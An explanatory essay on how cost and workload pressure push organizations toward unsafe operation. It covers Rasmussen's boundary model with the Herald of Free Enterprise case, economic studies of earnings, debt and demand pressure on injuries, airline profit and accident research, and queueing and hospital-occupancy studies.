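# How efficiency and workload pressure push systems toward the edge of safe operation

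## Rasmussen's model: work between three boundaries

A central idea in safety science is that organizations under steady pressure to save money and effort move in small steps toward the limit of what they can do safely, usually without anyone deciding to. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave this idea its best-known form in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), with a diagram in which three boundaries enclose the space where people work. Rasmussen began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Accident records then led him and his colleagues from the machinery to the operators and their displays, then to the people who plan the operators' work, and finally to management and law.

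One of the accidents behind the diagram is the capsize of the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. The ship had sailed with its bow doors open. Water ran onto the vehicle deck, which had no internal walls to contain it, and within minutes the ship lay on its side. The British government's page on the case, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives 193 deaths; the formal investigation had confirmed 188 by September 1987. The sailor who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked them had probably left for his station on the bridge. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light for them, so he assumed they were shut.

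Rasmussen starts his map of the accident much earlier, with a tree of causes that ends in the capsizing. Many of these causes are decisions that people made ashore. The shipyard added equipment, which added weight. Truck companies routinely sent overloaded vehicles, and the passenger department allowed too many people aboard. Rasmussen links these causes, along with the designers' stability analysis, to the ship's impaired stability. Operations managers then moved the ship to Zeebrugge, though its owners had built it for the route to Calais. The Zeebrugge ramp could not reach the upper vehicle deck, so the crew had to fill ballast tanks to lower the bow, and they sailed without restoring the trim. The tree also includes standing orders and time pressure from the same managers, the crew's working patterns, and "unsafe heuristics", or unsafe rules of thumb, which presumably include the captain's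 assumption about the doors.

On Rasmussen's reading, each of these parties was trying to be cost-effective, and together they created the conditions for the accident. The tree contains no sums of money, though, and some entries, such as the design of the berth at Calais, are hard to see as economies, so the common motive is his interpretation. His point about visibility is better supported. The manager who reassigned the ship had little reason to ask what the trucks weighed, and the truck companies knew nothing of ballast. Rasmussen later generalized this point with Inge Svedung, a risk researcher at the University of Karlstad. Their *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (2000) observes that the daily activities of such people may have no functional connection, and that they form a pattern only in hindsight, after an accident.

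### The case against human error

Accident investigators commonly work backwards along a chain of events until they reach an act that broke a rule. Rasmussen reports that such reviews often attribute 70 to 80 per cent of accidents to human error, and he thought the figure reflected this method. In real work, people never follow instructions to the letter, because each rule is written for one task and workers have several on hand at once. Civil servants can get the effect of a strike by obeying every rule. Even in nuclear power stations, where instructions are tightest, field researchers repeatedly found operators modifying them for sensible reasons, given the workload and timing. An investigator can therefore find a broken rule behind almost any accident, but could also find one when no accident has happened.

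People also choose how far back to follow the chain of causes. If they want safer ferries rather than someone to punish, they will look past the sleeping sailor to the people who set his working hours.

Rasmussen argues that removing the so-called root cause would only have delayed the accident, since some other ordinary slip would very likely have set it off later. The Herald is a hard case for that claim. Managers had dismissed requests for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, calling it a frivolous expense. With the light, the captain would have known the doors were open. Rasmussen could answer that the refusal was itself the kind of cost-cutting he describes, and that a hurried and overloaded ship would have gone on sailing. That is fair as a description of the company's general condition, but it hardly shows that the passengers would have died in a later accident.

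Rasmussen wanted to replace the chain of events with a description like the physics of gases. A physicist can predict where a gas will go from the walls of its container and the differences in pressure, without following single molecules and their collisions. Rasmussen's model similarly describes human work through a set of boundaries and a set of gradients.

### A courier between the boundaries

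A courier with a van has eighty parcels to deliver by evening. Her job fixes the addresses but little else, so she chooses the order of the stops, her speed, the gap to the car ahead, and whether to take a break. Rasmussen calls the range of such choices the space of possibilities. Workers and whole organizations move around inside it, choosing by criteria such as cost, effort, the risk of failure and the joy of exploring. A system's *operating point* is where it currently works in this space, with a particular cost, workload and risk. Rasmussen writes of activities and behaviour rather than operating points, but the term is convenient, and Marc Brooker uses it in *The Operations Gradient* to apply the model to the large computer services he builds as an engineer at Amazon.

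If the courier delivers too few parcels, the van costs more than it earns, and she has crossed the boundary to economic failure. If her round grows so long that she cannot or will not keep it up, she has crossed the boundary to unacceptable workload. Rasmussen calls the third boundary the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance". This *safety boundary* is the real limit beyond which an accident can occur. At 50 kilometres an hour, the van covers about 14 metres a second. If she needs a second and a half to react, and the van brakes as hard as the car in front, she must keep about 21 metres clear to be sure of stopping in time, so 21 metres is the safety boundary for her following distance. If she usually keeps 35 metres, her *safety margin*, the distance from the operating point to the safety boundary, is 14 metres.

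She does not know the figure of 21. She follows a rule from driving school, two seconds or 28 metres, and feels safe as long as she keeps to it. This is her *accepted limit*, the limit that people treat as safe. Rasmussen draws it as a separate line, the "perceived boundary", some way inside the real one, and labels the strip between them "error margin". The accepted limit can move with experience while the real boundary stays where it is.

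A *pressure*, or gradient, is a steady incentive that makes moves in one direction cheaper or easier than moves in the other. Management normally supplies a cost gradient. For example, the depot pays by the parcel and adds ten stops to the courier's round, which pushes her away from economic failure and toward exhaustion. The courier finds the effort gradient herself, because over many days she has ample opportunity to learn which ways of doing the round are less tiring. Her wish for an easier day pushes her back from exhaustion, but she cannot drop the ten stops. She can, however, skip the walk around the van before she reverses and leave a smaller gap to the car ahead. Both gradients favour such savings, and although nobody involved is against safety, no equally steady incentive holds her back from the safety boundary. Rasmussen does draw a counter-gradient there, from safety campaigns,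 but it works only as long as somebody keeps it up.

The same pressures would also lead the courier to buy a better street map, which would save time and money without reducing safety. The diagram doesn't show that she moves toward the safety boundary only when such savings have run short or when risky ones are easier to find.

Her days also vary because of roadworks, rain or a late start at the depot. Rasmussen likens such local variation to Brownian movement, the random motion of a tiny particle in a fluid as molecules hit it. The courier notices which days went quickly and repeats what she did, so the variation serves as a search, and the gradients give it a direction it would not have on its own. Over some months her usual gap shrinks from 35 metres to 30 and then to 25. This is *drift*, a gradual approach to the safety boundary through many small changes, each of them sensible to the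 person who makes it.

Variation also matters at the end of the process. Swings of five metres either way are harmless when her following distance averages 35 metres. When it averages 25, they sometimes bring her down to 20, a metre past the boundary, without any lapse that day. This is how, in Rasmussen's words, "a quite normal variation in somebody's behaviour" can release an accident. Crossing the boundary often does no harm. The car ahead has to brake hard at that moment, and in his account an accident may follow only if there is no way back across the boundary.

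Her schedule may contain twenty spare minutes. Resources like these, which current output does not need, are called *slack*. On a wet day the spare minutes protect her by letting her slow down. The half hour she spends in a queue at the depot protects nobody and is waste, though the two look much the same on a timesheet. *Visualizing healthcare system variability and resilience*, a study of patients after discharge from a Swedish psychiatric clinic, builds on Rasmussen's model and uses "capacity of manoeuvre" for the room to adjust that the three boundaries leave. Its background section links the drive for efficiency in modern health care to more control systems and less flexibility in daily work.

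The courier's following distance is only one of her protections. The garage maintains the tyres and brakes, and she wears a seat belt. *Defence in depth* means having several independent safeguards, so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. Rasmussen saw that, as a side effect, how close one person works to the edge depends on what other people have neglected. Suppose the garage, under its own cost pressure, puts off changing the tyres. The courier's safety boundary moves from 21 metres to perhaps 26, and she can't tell, because nothing goes wrong on an ordinary day. Rasmussen expected such defences to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. The Herald's captain was in the courier's position, because sailing without checking the doors was safe only as long as two other men did their jobs.

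An *optimizer* is anything that searches for higher values of some objective. The courier is one when she looks for a quicker round, and so are the depot's route-planning software, a whole firm, a market in which slow firms lose their contracts, and a trained AI system. Rasmussen was thinking of firms and markets. He thought that aggressive competition was making managers focus on short-term financial survival, while technology was changing faster than management, and management faster than law. Rasmussen and Svedung recall a marine safety official who, after a fire on the ferry Scandinavian Star, warned on television that ships might become less safe as banks and investors increasingly replaced shipping professionals in running them.

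### Court reports, and a diagram without units

Rasmussen draws his evidence for migration from court reports on the Herald, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India and the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. He concludes that these accidents came from "a systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under pressure for cost-effectiveness in a competitive environment, not from a coincidence of independent failures. Rasmussen and Svedung repeat the claim nearly word for word three years later. Chernobyl fits it badly, because the Soviet state ran the reactor and whatever pressure its operators felt did not come from commercial rivals.

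The method that Rasmussen and Svedung developed also starts from accidents. They choose ones typical of an industry, trace the causes of each, and record the decision-makers who contributed to it on a map called an AcciMap. Rasmussen's example is a truck that went off the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. His map links a boulder at the roadside and the truck's speed to the company's transport schedules, the road-maintenance budget and national transport policy. An analyst can use such a map to find the people who could make the next accident less likely. The maps are weak evidence for migration toward the boundary, though, because they cover only cases that ended in accidents. They leave out haulage firms that had the same schedules and neglected roads but no spill. Without those firms, we can't tell how often cost pressure pushes a firm to the boundary and how often a firm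 stays well clear of it despite decades of the same pressure.

Court reports do not record a trajectory either. They describe the organization at the time of the accident, plus whatever history witnesses remember in light of it. To observe migration directly, researchers would have to measure the same ferry line or hospital ward repeatedly over years, starting before anyone knew the outcome. The field studies of nuclear operators come closer because researchers observed normal work. They support the premise that people adapt their work to its load, but do not establish whether the adaptation moves toward the safety boundary.

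The model is qualitative, and its diagram has no units. The courier's margin can be measured in metres only because the example tracks a single quantity. It is unclear what scale could combine a ferry company's crew hours, ballast and truck weights. Rasmussen doesn't specify where the boundary lies or how fast systems migrate, so migration might take weeks or half a century. He writes in the caption that migration is "very likely" under "strong gradients", but he doesn't define how strong a gradient must be. A clean record is consistent with the model whether a company works far from the boundary or right beside it, so no single company can refute the model.

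*Transgressing the boundaries*, an essay on the blog Surfing Complexity, compares Rasmussen's model with the work of David Woods, a safety researcher with a background in aviation. Woods thinks of a system as having an envelope, like the range of speeds and altitudes within which an aircraft can fly. Crossing any edge of the envelope can cause an accident, whereas only one of Rasmussen's boundaries has to do with accidents. In Rasmussen's model, pressure moves the operating point toward that boundary, while Woods sees pressure as a source of brittleness, which makes a system cope badly once it gets near an edge. According to the essay, Rasmussen's other two boundaries are generally out of reach because the natural pressure leads away from them. That may be true of the diagram, but in practice firms do go bankrupt and exhausted staff do resign.

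Rasmussen was cautious about where the safety boundary lies. He thought risk analysis could be used to state the conditions of safe operation explicitly for power stations and chemical plants, which are tightly structured and have multiple technical barriers. He wrote that this was "still a research issue" for less structured kinds of work.

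## How cost pressure reduces safety, and by how much

Rasmussen's diagram shows the direction of pressure but not its size. Economists have come closer to measuring it by comparing injuries at workplaces when money was short or output was urgent with injuries at the same or similar workplaces in calmer periods. For an ordinary difference in pressure, injury or accident rates usually differ by roughly 5 to 15 per cent. The direction of the effect is less settled than its size, because some researchers find more harm in good times.

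### From the earnings forecast to the factory floor

A listed company's most pressing target is often the quarterly profit that stock analysts forecast, because investors may sell if the company falls short. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that eBay's shares lost 22 per cent when the company missed a forecast by a penny. Late in a quarter, executives have little time to find new customers, but they can still ask existing staff for more output and hold back spending that won't bring in money before the quarter ends.

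Much safety spending, such as replacing worn parts, training people and keeping a faulty machine locked until someone repairs it, costs money or output now and pays back slowly, through injuries that do not happen. Safety managers who talked to Cohn and Wardlaw for *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) repeatedly named budget limits as an obstacle. A plant manager with a cost target can postpone a training day and show the saving the same month. Companies do not generally track what they spend on safety, so the accounts won't show what the manager gave up. The US Chemical Safety Board traced the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, at least in part to an explicit decision to save money by leaving a worn valve in place.

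Cost pressure eventually reaches the person doing the work. Alcoa, the aluminium company, once set a speed limit of four miles an hour for forklifts on a production floor to reduce collisions. A supervisor who needs more pallets by Friday can count the pallets, but would have to watch the driver to know how fast he went.

### Paying for output when nobody counts care

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows what an employer should do when it wants both output and care (of a machine, for example) from a worker but can measure only output. In the model, the worker minds only the total effort, so an hour of oiling the machine is no harder than an hour of production. The worker will also do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it between the two tasks as the employer asks.

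Suppose the worker is Rasmussen's courier, who does not mind working eight hours, and that a day of T hours causes her discomfort equivalent to losing £5 × (T − 8)². On a flat wage she works eight hours. She is indifferent about how to divide them, so she does what the depot asks and spends seven on deliveries and one on checking the tyres, load and mirrors. Then the depot adds a bonus of £10 for every hour's worth of parcels. An hour of checks now costs her £10 in lost bonus, so she drops them. She also lengthens her day to nine hours, where the extra discomfort of working slightly longer equals the extra bonus. Her delivery time therefore rises from seven hours to nine. With a bonus of only £1, she would work just six minutes longer but would still drop the checks.

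Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that output produced without any care is worth nothing to the employer. The best bonus for output is then zero, even if the worker doesn't mind an uncertain income. This offers one explanation of why so many firms pay fixed wages when they could easily count output, which had puzzled economists.

The all-or-nothing outcome depends on hours being perfectly interchangeable. In a more general version the worker keeps up some care without pay, perhaps from pride or habit. If risk does not bother her, the best bonus per unit of output is

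α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on output, and B₂ is the value of a little more care. C₂₂ measures how quickly care becomes tiresome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much extra output work adds to the burden of care. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care she drops for each extra unit of effort on output. If output is worth 10, care is worth 15 and the ratio is 0.4, the best bonus is 10 − (15 × 0.4) = 4, well below the full value of the output. At a ratio of 0.7, the best bonus falls just below zero, and the employer would do better to reward her for producing less. The bonus should be weaker still if she dislikes risk and her output is hard to measure exactly.

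The employer can also make a maintenance worker on a flat wage responsible for the machines and pay only the production workers by the piece, or it can forbid the competing activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often check quality carefully.

In the model, though, the employer values care and sets pay to protect it. Real employers have less reason to do so when others, such as the injured worker or a ferry's passengers, bear much of the loss from an accident. The manager who sets the bonus may also have an output target. The model is therefore better for explaining how a bonus displaces care than for predicting which firms will let that happen.

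### Earnings forecasts and debt

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compares injury rates at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with rates at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. A firm that beats the forecast by a penny has probably strained to do so. The sample was 35,350 establishment-years (one site in one year) from 868 firms, according to Caskey and Ozel's summary, reprinted in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). Injury and illness rates were 5 to 15 per cent higher in periods when a firm met or just beat its forecast. In the raw figures, according to the trade publication OHS Insider, the rate was about one worker in 24 a year, compared with one in 27 at the other firms.

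The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which fits both ways the target could affect safety. Some firms must have strained to meet their targets and still missed. Because those firms are in the comparison group, the measured gap is probably too small. But a rush of orders could also lift a company just past its forecast and tire its workers, even if nobody was trying to hit the target.

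Analysts' forecasts may strain a firm, but their scrutiny may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers at firms with more analyst coverage also talk about safety more often when they present their earnings.

Cohn and Wardlaw compared firms' debt with injury logs collected by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covering 43,721 establishment-years from 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt was higher by one standard deviation (22 per cent of its assets), its establishments had 5.6 per cent more injuries the following year. At the average rate of about four injuries per hundred workers, that is one more injury a year for every 430 workers. Injuries that caused at least a day of missed work rose by 6.5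 per cent. Debt predicted injuries up to two years later, but injuries did not predict later debt, which counts against the idea that accidents drive firms to borrow. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this relation disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each establishment only with itself over time. They caution that the debt result is not strong evidence of causation.

Cohn and Wardlaw looked for changes in firms' cash that had nothing to do with safety. A 2004 law let US companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35. In 2007 credit markets seized up, which hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due then. Oil rose from around $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, which gave oil companies more to spend on their other businesses. For the first two events, Cohn and Wardlaw paired each affected establishment with a similar unaffected one,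 and they used a similar method for oil. Injuries generally fell where cash increased and rose where it decreased, especially in firms with more debt. The estimates imply 8.4 to 11.9 per cent fewer injuries for a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow. The oil test covers only 150 establishments of 19 firms, but a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in all three episodes to explain the results.

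Lenders sometimes apply cost pressure directly. Loan contracts contain covenants, conditions such as a ceiling on debt, and a breach gives the lender a say in running the company. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety for ordinary employees worsens after such breaches and attributes this to the cost-cutting that creditors impose.

By contrast, an older study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small, that it did not control for permanent differences between firms, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

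### More injuries when metal prices rise

Safety takes time away from production, and that time is worth most when business is good, so cost pressure can come from high demand as well as from a shortage of money. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2022) examines US metal mines from 1983 to 2015. World markets set the prices of the 16 commodities in the sample, and no single American mine can move them, so price changes don't depend on what a mine's managers think about safety.

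In their model a mine's accidents, A, depend on its output q, its safety training T and its safety equipment E. A change in the price p alters accidents in three ways:

dA/dp = A_q × dq/dp + A_T × dT/dq × dq/dp + A_E × dE/dp

The first term is positive because a mine increases output by working faster and moving into more dangerous ground. The second is positive because workers who spend more time digging have less time for training. The third is negative because a profitable mine can borrow more cheaply to buy better equipment. In theory, the sum could be positive or negative.

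In the data, the two harmful effects outweighed the helpful one. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1 per cent, the mine used 0.33 per cent more working hours in the next quarter, and injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15 per cent. Government inspectors also found 0.13 per cent more violations, and 0.05 per cent more of those they attributed to the employer's negligence or wilful act. If the same proportion holds for large changes, a 50 per cent price rise would raise the injury and illness rate by 6 to 8 per cent.

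Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of extra cash from the effect of a stronger incentive to put output ahead of safety. Many mines belong to companies that also mine other metals. If the price of copper rises, for example, the owner's gold mine may receive some of the extra cash, but its gold is worth no more than before, so an hour of training costs it no more in lost output. Injuries fell at mines in that position. This reconciles much of the earlier research, which found that poor firms had more injuries than rich ones but that injuries rose in economic booms.

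More people get hurt in mines during price booms, when the mines are far from economic failure. This complicates Rasmussen's picture, in which management pushes the operating point away from economic failure. The prospect of extra profit is apparently enough to create pressure toward the edge of safe operation.

The result probably came from managers changing how mines used their hours. Piece rates do not explain it, since wage surveys showed that mines paid mostly by time, and Charles and colleagues found no evidence that miners' bonuses varied with metal prices. Flat wages, the remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed, offer little protection if the people who plan the shifts respond to metal prices themselves.

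In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues measured the same trade-off when the pressure for safety rose. They studied coal mines after a disaster elsewhere in the same state, which led managers to expect accidents to cost them more. In the second year after the disaster, productivity was 11 per cent lower and accident rates were 18 to 80 per cent lower. Even the low end of that range suggests that a mine can become considerably safer by giving up some output. But by standard estimates of the value of a life and the cost of an injury, the lost output was worth 2.51 times as much as the added safety. On those estimates, the mines were not obviously too careless before the disaster. Some of the movement that Rasmussen describes may be a reasonable trade, at least until it reaches the safety boundary.

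### Airlines at their profit targets

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, the economist Nancy Rose (1990) tested whether an airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses, predicted its accidents the following year. She followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, when accidents were becoming much rarer across the industry. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, which is one standard deviation, went with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 instead of 3.42 per million departures. That estimate is imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with its own average. The link can therefore hardly come only from some airlines having managers who are good at both profit and safety.

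The link was strongest among the smaller carriers in her sample. She found no clear effect on accidents for the largest carriers, perhaps because the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, supervises them more closely. Small and large carriers differed more sharply on incidents, which are hazardous events without serious injury or major damage. Each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but at large ones reported incidents increased with profit.

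Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, proposed a curved relationship between profit and accident risk in place of Rose's straight line. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that he studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, which had 915 accidents ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Risk was highest when an airline's profit was very close to its target. An accident was 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent that profit was above or below the target. The pattern held when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously cuts safety to meet a profit target, and thinks people take more risk near a goal without noticing.

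Caskey and Ozel found a similar peak at the target in other industries, using forecasts from outside the firm. Rose's findings on airlines are harder to reconcile with Madsen's, because an airline making heavy losses should be dangerous by her account and safe by his. The two may be measuring different things. Madsen's safe airlines are those doing much better or much worse than in their own recent past. A carrier that earns a thin margin every year is therefore unprofitable by Rose's measure but on target by Madsen's.

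Gaba and Greve found a case in which low profits favour safety. Among airlines with equally bad safety records, they write in BusinessDay, those with low profits were 50 per cent more likely to sell aircraft than those with high profits. They think prosperous airlines feel secure enough to let the problem wait. In a summary for the business school INSEAD, they accept that safety records tend to worsen when margins are low. They suggest that both findings can hold because the executives who buy and sell aircraft know a crash could finish the company, while managers further down see less of the danger and may save money in ways that add to it.

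### Injury counts and the distance to the boundary

These studies measured how harm changes when pressure changes, and none of them observed an operating point approaching a boundary. If injuries at a mine rise in the quarter after a price increase and fall once the price drops back, the mine is adjusting to its circumstances. Drift would mean that injuries, or the risk of them, kept growing while the price stayed constant.

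The statistical methods also make drift hard to see. Comparing each establishment only with itself removes whatever is constant about it, and allowing for each year separately removes whatever affects every firm at once. Both steps guard against false conclusions, but they would remove most of the effect of the pressure Rasmussen had in mind, which acts steadily on a whole industry for thirty years.

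The injury statistics also consist mostly of minor harms such as sprains, falls and bruises. These happen however close a firm is to disaster, so a firm could lose most of its margin against an explosion while its count of minor injuries stayed flat. A rise of 5 or 10 per cent in the injury rate looks more like a gradual decline in safety than the crossing of a sharp limit. Disasters are too rare for this kind of analysis. The airlines in Rose's study averaged one fatal accident each every six years, so she had to pool fatal accidents with less serious ones.

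High demand can increase injuries even when no one neglects safety. New workers make mistakes, long shifts tire people, and in mining, high prices make it worthwhile to dig in unstable ground that managers would otherwise avoid. Charles and colleagues found that neither hours nor workers' length of service fully explained their result. The additional violations suggest that neglect played some part, but they don't show how much. Studies of crowded hospital wards come closer to isolating the effect of workload.

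The injury data also come from firms' own logs, and a manager who is hiding a bad quarter has reason to hide injuries too. That would make the true effect of financial pressure larger than the estimates. Booms could distort the figures in the opposite direction if workers report more injuries when their jobs feel secure, though Charles and colleagues conclude that reporting alone does not explain their result. Rose found that international flights had only 1 to 5 per cent of the incidents she would have expected on domestic ones, which she thought was at least partly due to under-reporting. The large airlines whose incidents rose with their profits may just have been better at filing reports.

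## Workload and the loss of spare capacity

Workload is easier to study in hospitals than in mines and factories. Hospital records show how many patients each department had at midnight, so researchers can compare the same department on crowded and quiet days. Strokes also occur regardless of how crowded a department is.

Hospitals also need spare beds for unexpected patients. An empty staffed bed earns nothing and costs nearly as much as a full one, so a manager under cost pressure will want to fill it. But in a simple queueing model, the value of an empty bed rises steeply as the other beds fill.

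### Waiting for one scanner

Suppose a hospital has one scanner, a scan takes 20 minutes on average, and patients arrive at random. The scanner's *utilization*, u, is the share of the time it is in use. If we measure the average wait, W, in scans rather than minutes, then

W = u / (1 − u)

An arriving patient waits for everybody already there, and each of them needs one scan's time on average, so the average wait W, measured in scan times, equals the average number of people present. That number also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each patient stays. On average, u patients arrive during one scan, and each stays for W + 1 scan times, which is the wait plus their own scan. Therefore W = u(W + 1), which rearranges to W = u/(1 − u).

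At 80 per cent utilization the average patient waits for 4 scans, or 80 minutes. At 90 per cent the wait is 9 scans, or three hours, and at 95 per cent it is 19 scans, more than six hours. Going from 90 to 95 per cent lets the hospital scan about 6 per cent more people but more than doubles the average wait.

Nobody can save a scanner's idle minutes for later. If a difficult patient puts the day 30 minutes behind, a scanner at 80 per cent utilization has 12 spare minutes an hour and catches up in two and a half hours on average. At 95 per cent it has three spare minutes an hour and needs ten hours, by which time something else has probably delayed it again.

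The formula holds only if patients arrive independently of one another, at the same average rate all day, and none of them leaves before being scanned. Scan times must also follow an exponential distribution, which means that they vary widely and that the time a scan has already taken doesn't help predict how much is left. Waits in real hospitals are shorter than the formula predicts because appointments make arrivals more regular, and patients in a shared queue can use whichever scanner is free first. With ten scanners in use 90 per cent of the time, the average wait is only about two-thirds of the length of a scan, though it more than doubles at 95 per cent. A large hospital can therefore run closer to capacity than a small one without longer delays.

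The formula also assumes that staff work at the same speed however long the queue gets.

### When a hospital goes solid

*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applies Rasmussen's diagram to hospitals. The title is slang from nuclear power stations, where a boiler normally holds both water and steam. When it fills completely with water, it "goes solid", and its behaviour changes suddenly and becomes hard to control.

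A hospital normally has some spare capacity. If intensive care is full, nurses can keep a new patient in the recovery room or the emergency department for a while, so trouble in one unit hardly affects the others. Cook and Rasmussen call this loose coupling. When every unit is full, a small delay in one place can stop work somewhere else.

Their main case comes from a large American hospital. Near the end of a routine operation on patient A, a nurse rang the recovery room to say that A was coming, but the recovery room had no space. One of its places held patient B, who should have gone straight from surgery to intensive care, but patient C was in the intensive care bed. C was well enough for an ordinary ward, but patient D was in the ward bed, ready to go home and waiting for a relative to fetch him. Patient A therefore could not leave the operating theatre until D's relative arrived.

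The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators paired each operation with a discharge expected at the same time, and senior managers joined in decisions about individual beds. This makes full use of the beds as long as nothing runs late and no patient gets worse. In another case, staff cancelled an operation when the patient was already under anaesthetic, because the intensive care patient whose bed they needed had deteriorated and could not be moved. They had started the anaesthetic before a bed was free, as had become routine.

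Cook and Rasmussen argue that going solid makes a hospital's operating point move in bigger jumps, just as a courier's following distance might begin to vary by twenty metres instead of five. They do not claim that a full hospital has reached the safety boundary. The jumps are most dangerous when a long spell without accidents has let the accepted limit creep outward. Cook and Rasmussen's evidence comes from cases supplied by clinicians and administrators, and they do not count how often full hospitals harm patients or how often they cope.

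Some of the shortage comes from staff protecting themselves against it. A doctor may keep a patient who is ready to leave in an intensive care bed until the doctor's own next surgical patient needs it. A ward may report that an empty bed is still being "cleaned". These moves make sense to the people making them, because anyone who gives up a bed honestly will probably lose it to another unit. But suppose patients need 18 of a hospital's 20 intensive care beds, or 90 per cent. If staff hold one bed back, the other 19 run at about 95 per cent, waits lengthen, and everybody has more reason to hide a bed.

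*Developing a System Resilience Approach to the Improvement of Patient Safety* (Williams, 2011) describes similar loops in two English hospitals, which Williams studied during consecutive winter months. Williams, a former hospital chief executive, had to add a fourth boundary to Rasmussen's diagram, for failure to meet government targets. During a norovirus outbreak, responses included opening extra beds and putting more medical patients on other departments' wards. He argues that as the hospitals became overcrowded, loops in which crowding causes more crowding came to dominate.

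A hospital can stay solid for weeks partly because treating more patients lowers the cost of each. A ward that costs £10,000 a day costs £625 per patient with 16 patients and £526 with 19. Cook and Rasmussen expect the hospital's finances to improve, particularly if it avoids expensive failures. Stringfellow, Dierks and Leveson explain in *Healthcare Industry Incentive Structures Pressure System Operators* that, until shortly before they wrote, US insurers also paid hospitals to treat complications the hospitals had caused. Surgeons under pressure to do more cases could rush, or operate without an anaesthetist and direct a nurse to manage the anaesthesia. Insurers then stopped paying for most complications. In Stringfellow and colleagues' simulation, complications increased after this change because hospitals made up the lost income by taking still more patients. The result depends on that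 assumption, and real hospitals might respond by taking more care.

Running at full capacity may also be less profitable than it looks. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, studied the trauma department of a big city hospital and found that overworked doctors brought in less revenue per patient. The loss came through the paperwork where doctors record the severity of each case, which determines what the hospital can charge.

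### Working faster, then slower

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tested whether hospital staff work at a constant speed, as most models of hospital queues assume. Using records of 17,000 trips on which porters moved patients around one large American teaching hospital, they measured load as the share of porters who were busy. Trips averaged 13 minutes and took about 3 per cent less time when load was 20 per cent higher. But after four hours with load ten percentage points above the norm for the shift, trips took about 1 per cent longer.

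The same hospital's heart and chest surgery unit treated 2,740 patients between 2003 and 2006, who stayed 13 days on average. A 10 per cent rise in the number of patients was associated with stays about 20 per cent shorter, though few patients experienced a change in load that large. Sustained load again had a drawback, as the next patients stayed about six hours longer after a week in which load ran one percentage point above average.

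Kc and Terwiesch found no clear link between the average load during a patient's stay and deaths in hospital, but they did find a link with overwork in the week before the patient arrived. When load over that week had been ten points above normal, the risk of dying in hospital rose by 2.2 percentage points, from an average of 6.8 per cent to about 9 per cent. The estimate is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from a 7 per cent to a 90 per cent increase in the odds of death. Busy periods also led the unit to discharge people early, and each day of early discharge raised a patient's odds of dying within the next month by 14 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of patients died in that month, so this accounts for less than one extra death per thousand.

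Working faster is a kind of slack that people can use up. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found an N-shaped relationship between occupancy and length of stay. As occupancy rises, length of stay first increases, then falls as staff hurry, and rises again at the highest levels because they can no longer compensate. The queue then grows faster than the formula predicts, because each patient takes longer, which pushes utilization up further.

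### A tipping point at 92.5 per cent

Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013), in *Stress on the Ward*, asked whether hospital deaths rise gradually with occupancy or only beyond some level. They expected a threshold because a department can absorb extra demand in several ways before its patients suffer. It first fills its empty beds. Then managers can pay for overtime, bring in agency nurses and cancel planned operations, and staff can work harder and treat the sickest patients first. Once these options run out, doctors and nurses cut corners even on seriously ill patients, and stress impairs their memory and decision-making.

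Kuntz and colleagues studied 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals in 2004 and 2005. All the patients had one of six dangerous conditions, such as a stroke, a heart attack or pneumonia. The researchers followed each patient for up to seven days after the day of admission and recorded the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far. They then fitted two connected straight lines and estimated from the data where the lines met.

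The best-fitting model had a bend at 92.5 per cent occupancy, with a confidence interval from 88.9 to 96. Deaths rose steeply with occupancy above the bend, but occupancy had no detectable effect below it. An estimated 78 of the 4,247 deaths, or about one in 55, were due to occupancy above the bend. Only 17 per cent of patients experienced such crowding, however, and it accounted for an estimated one in seven deaths among them.

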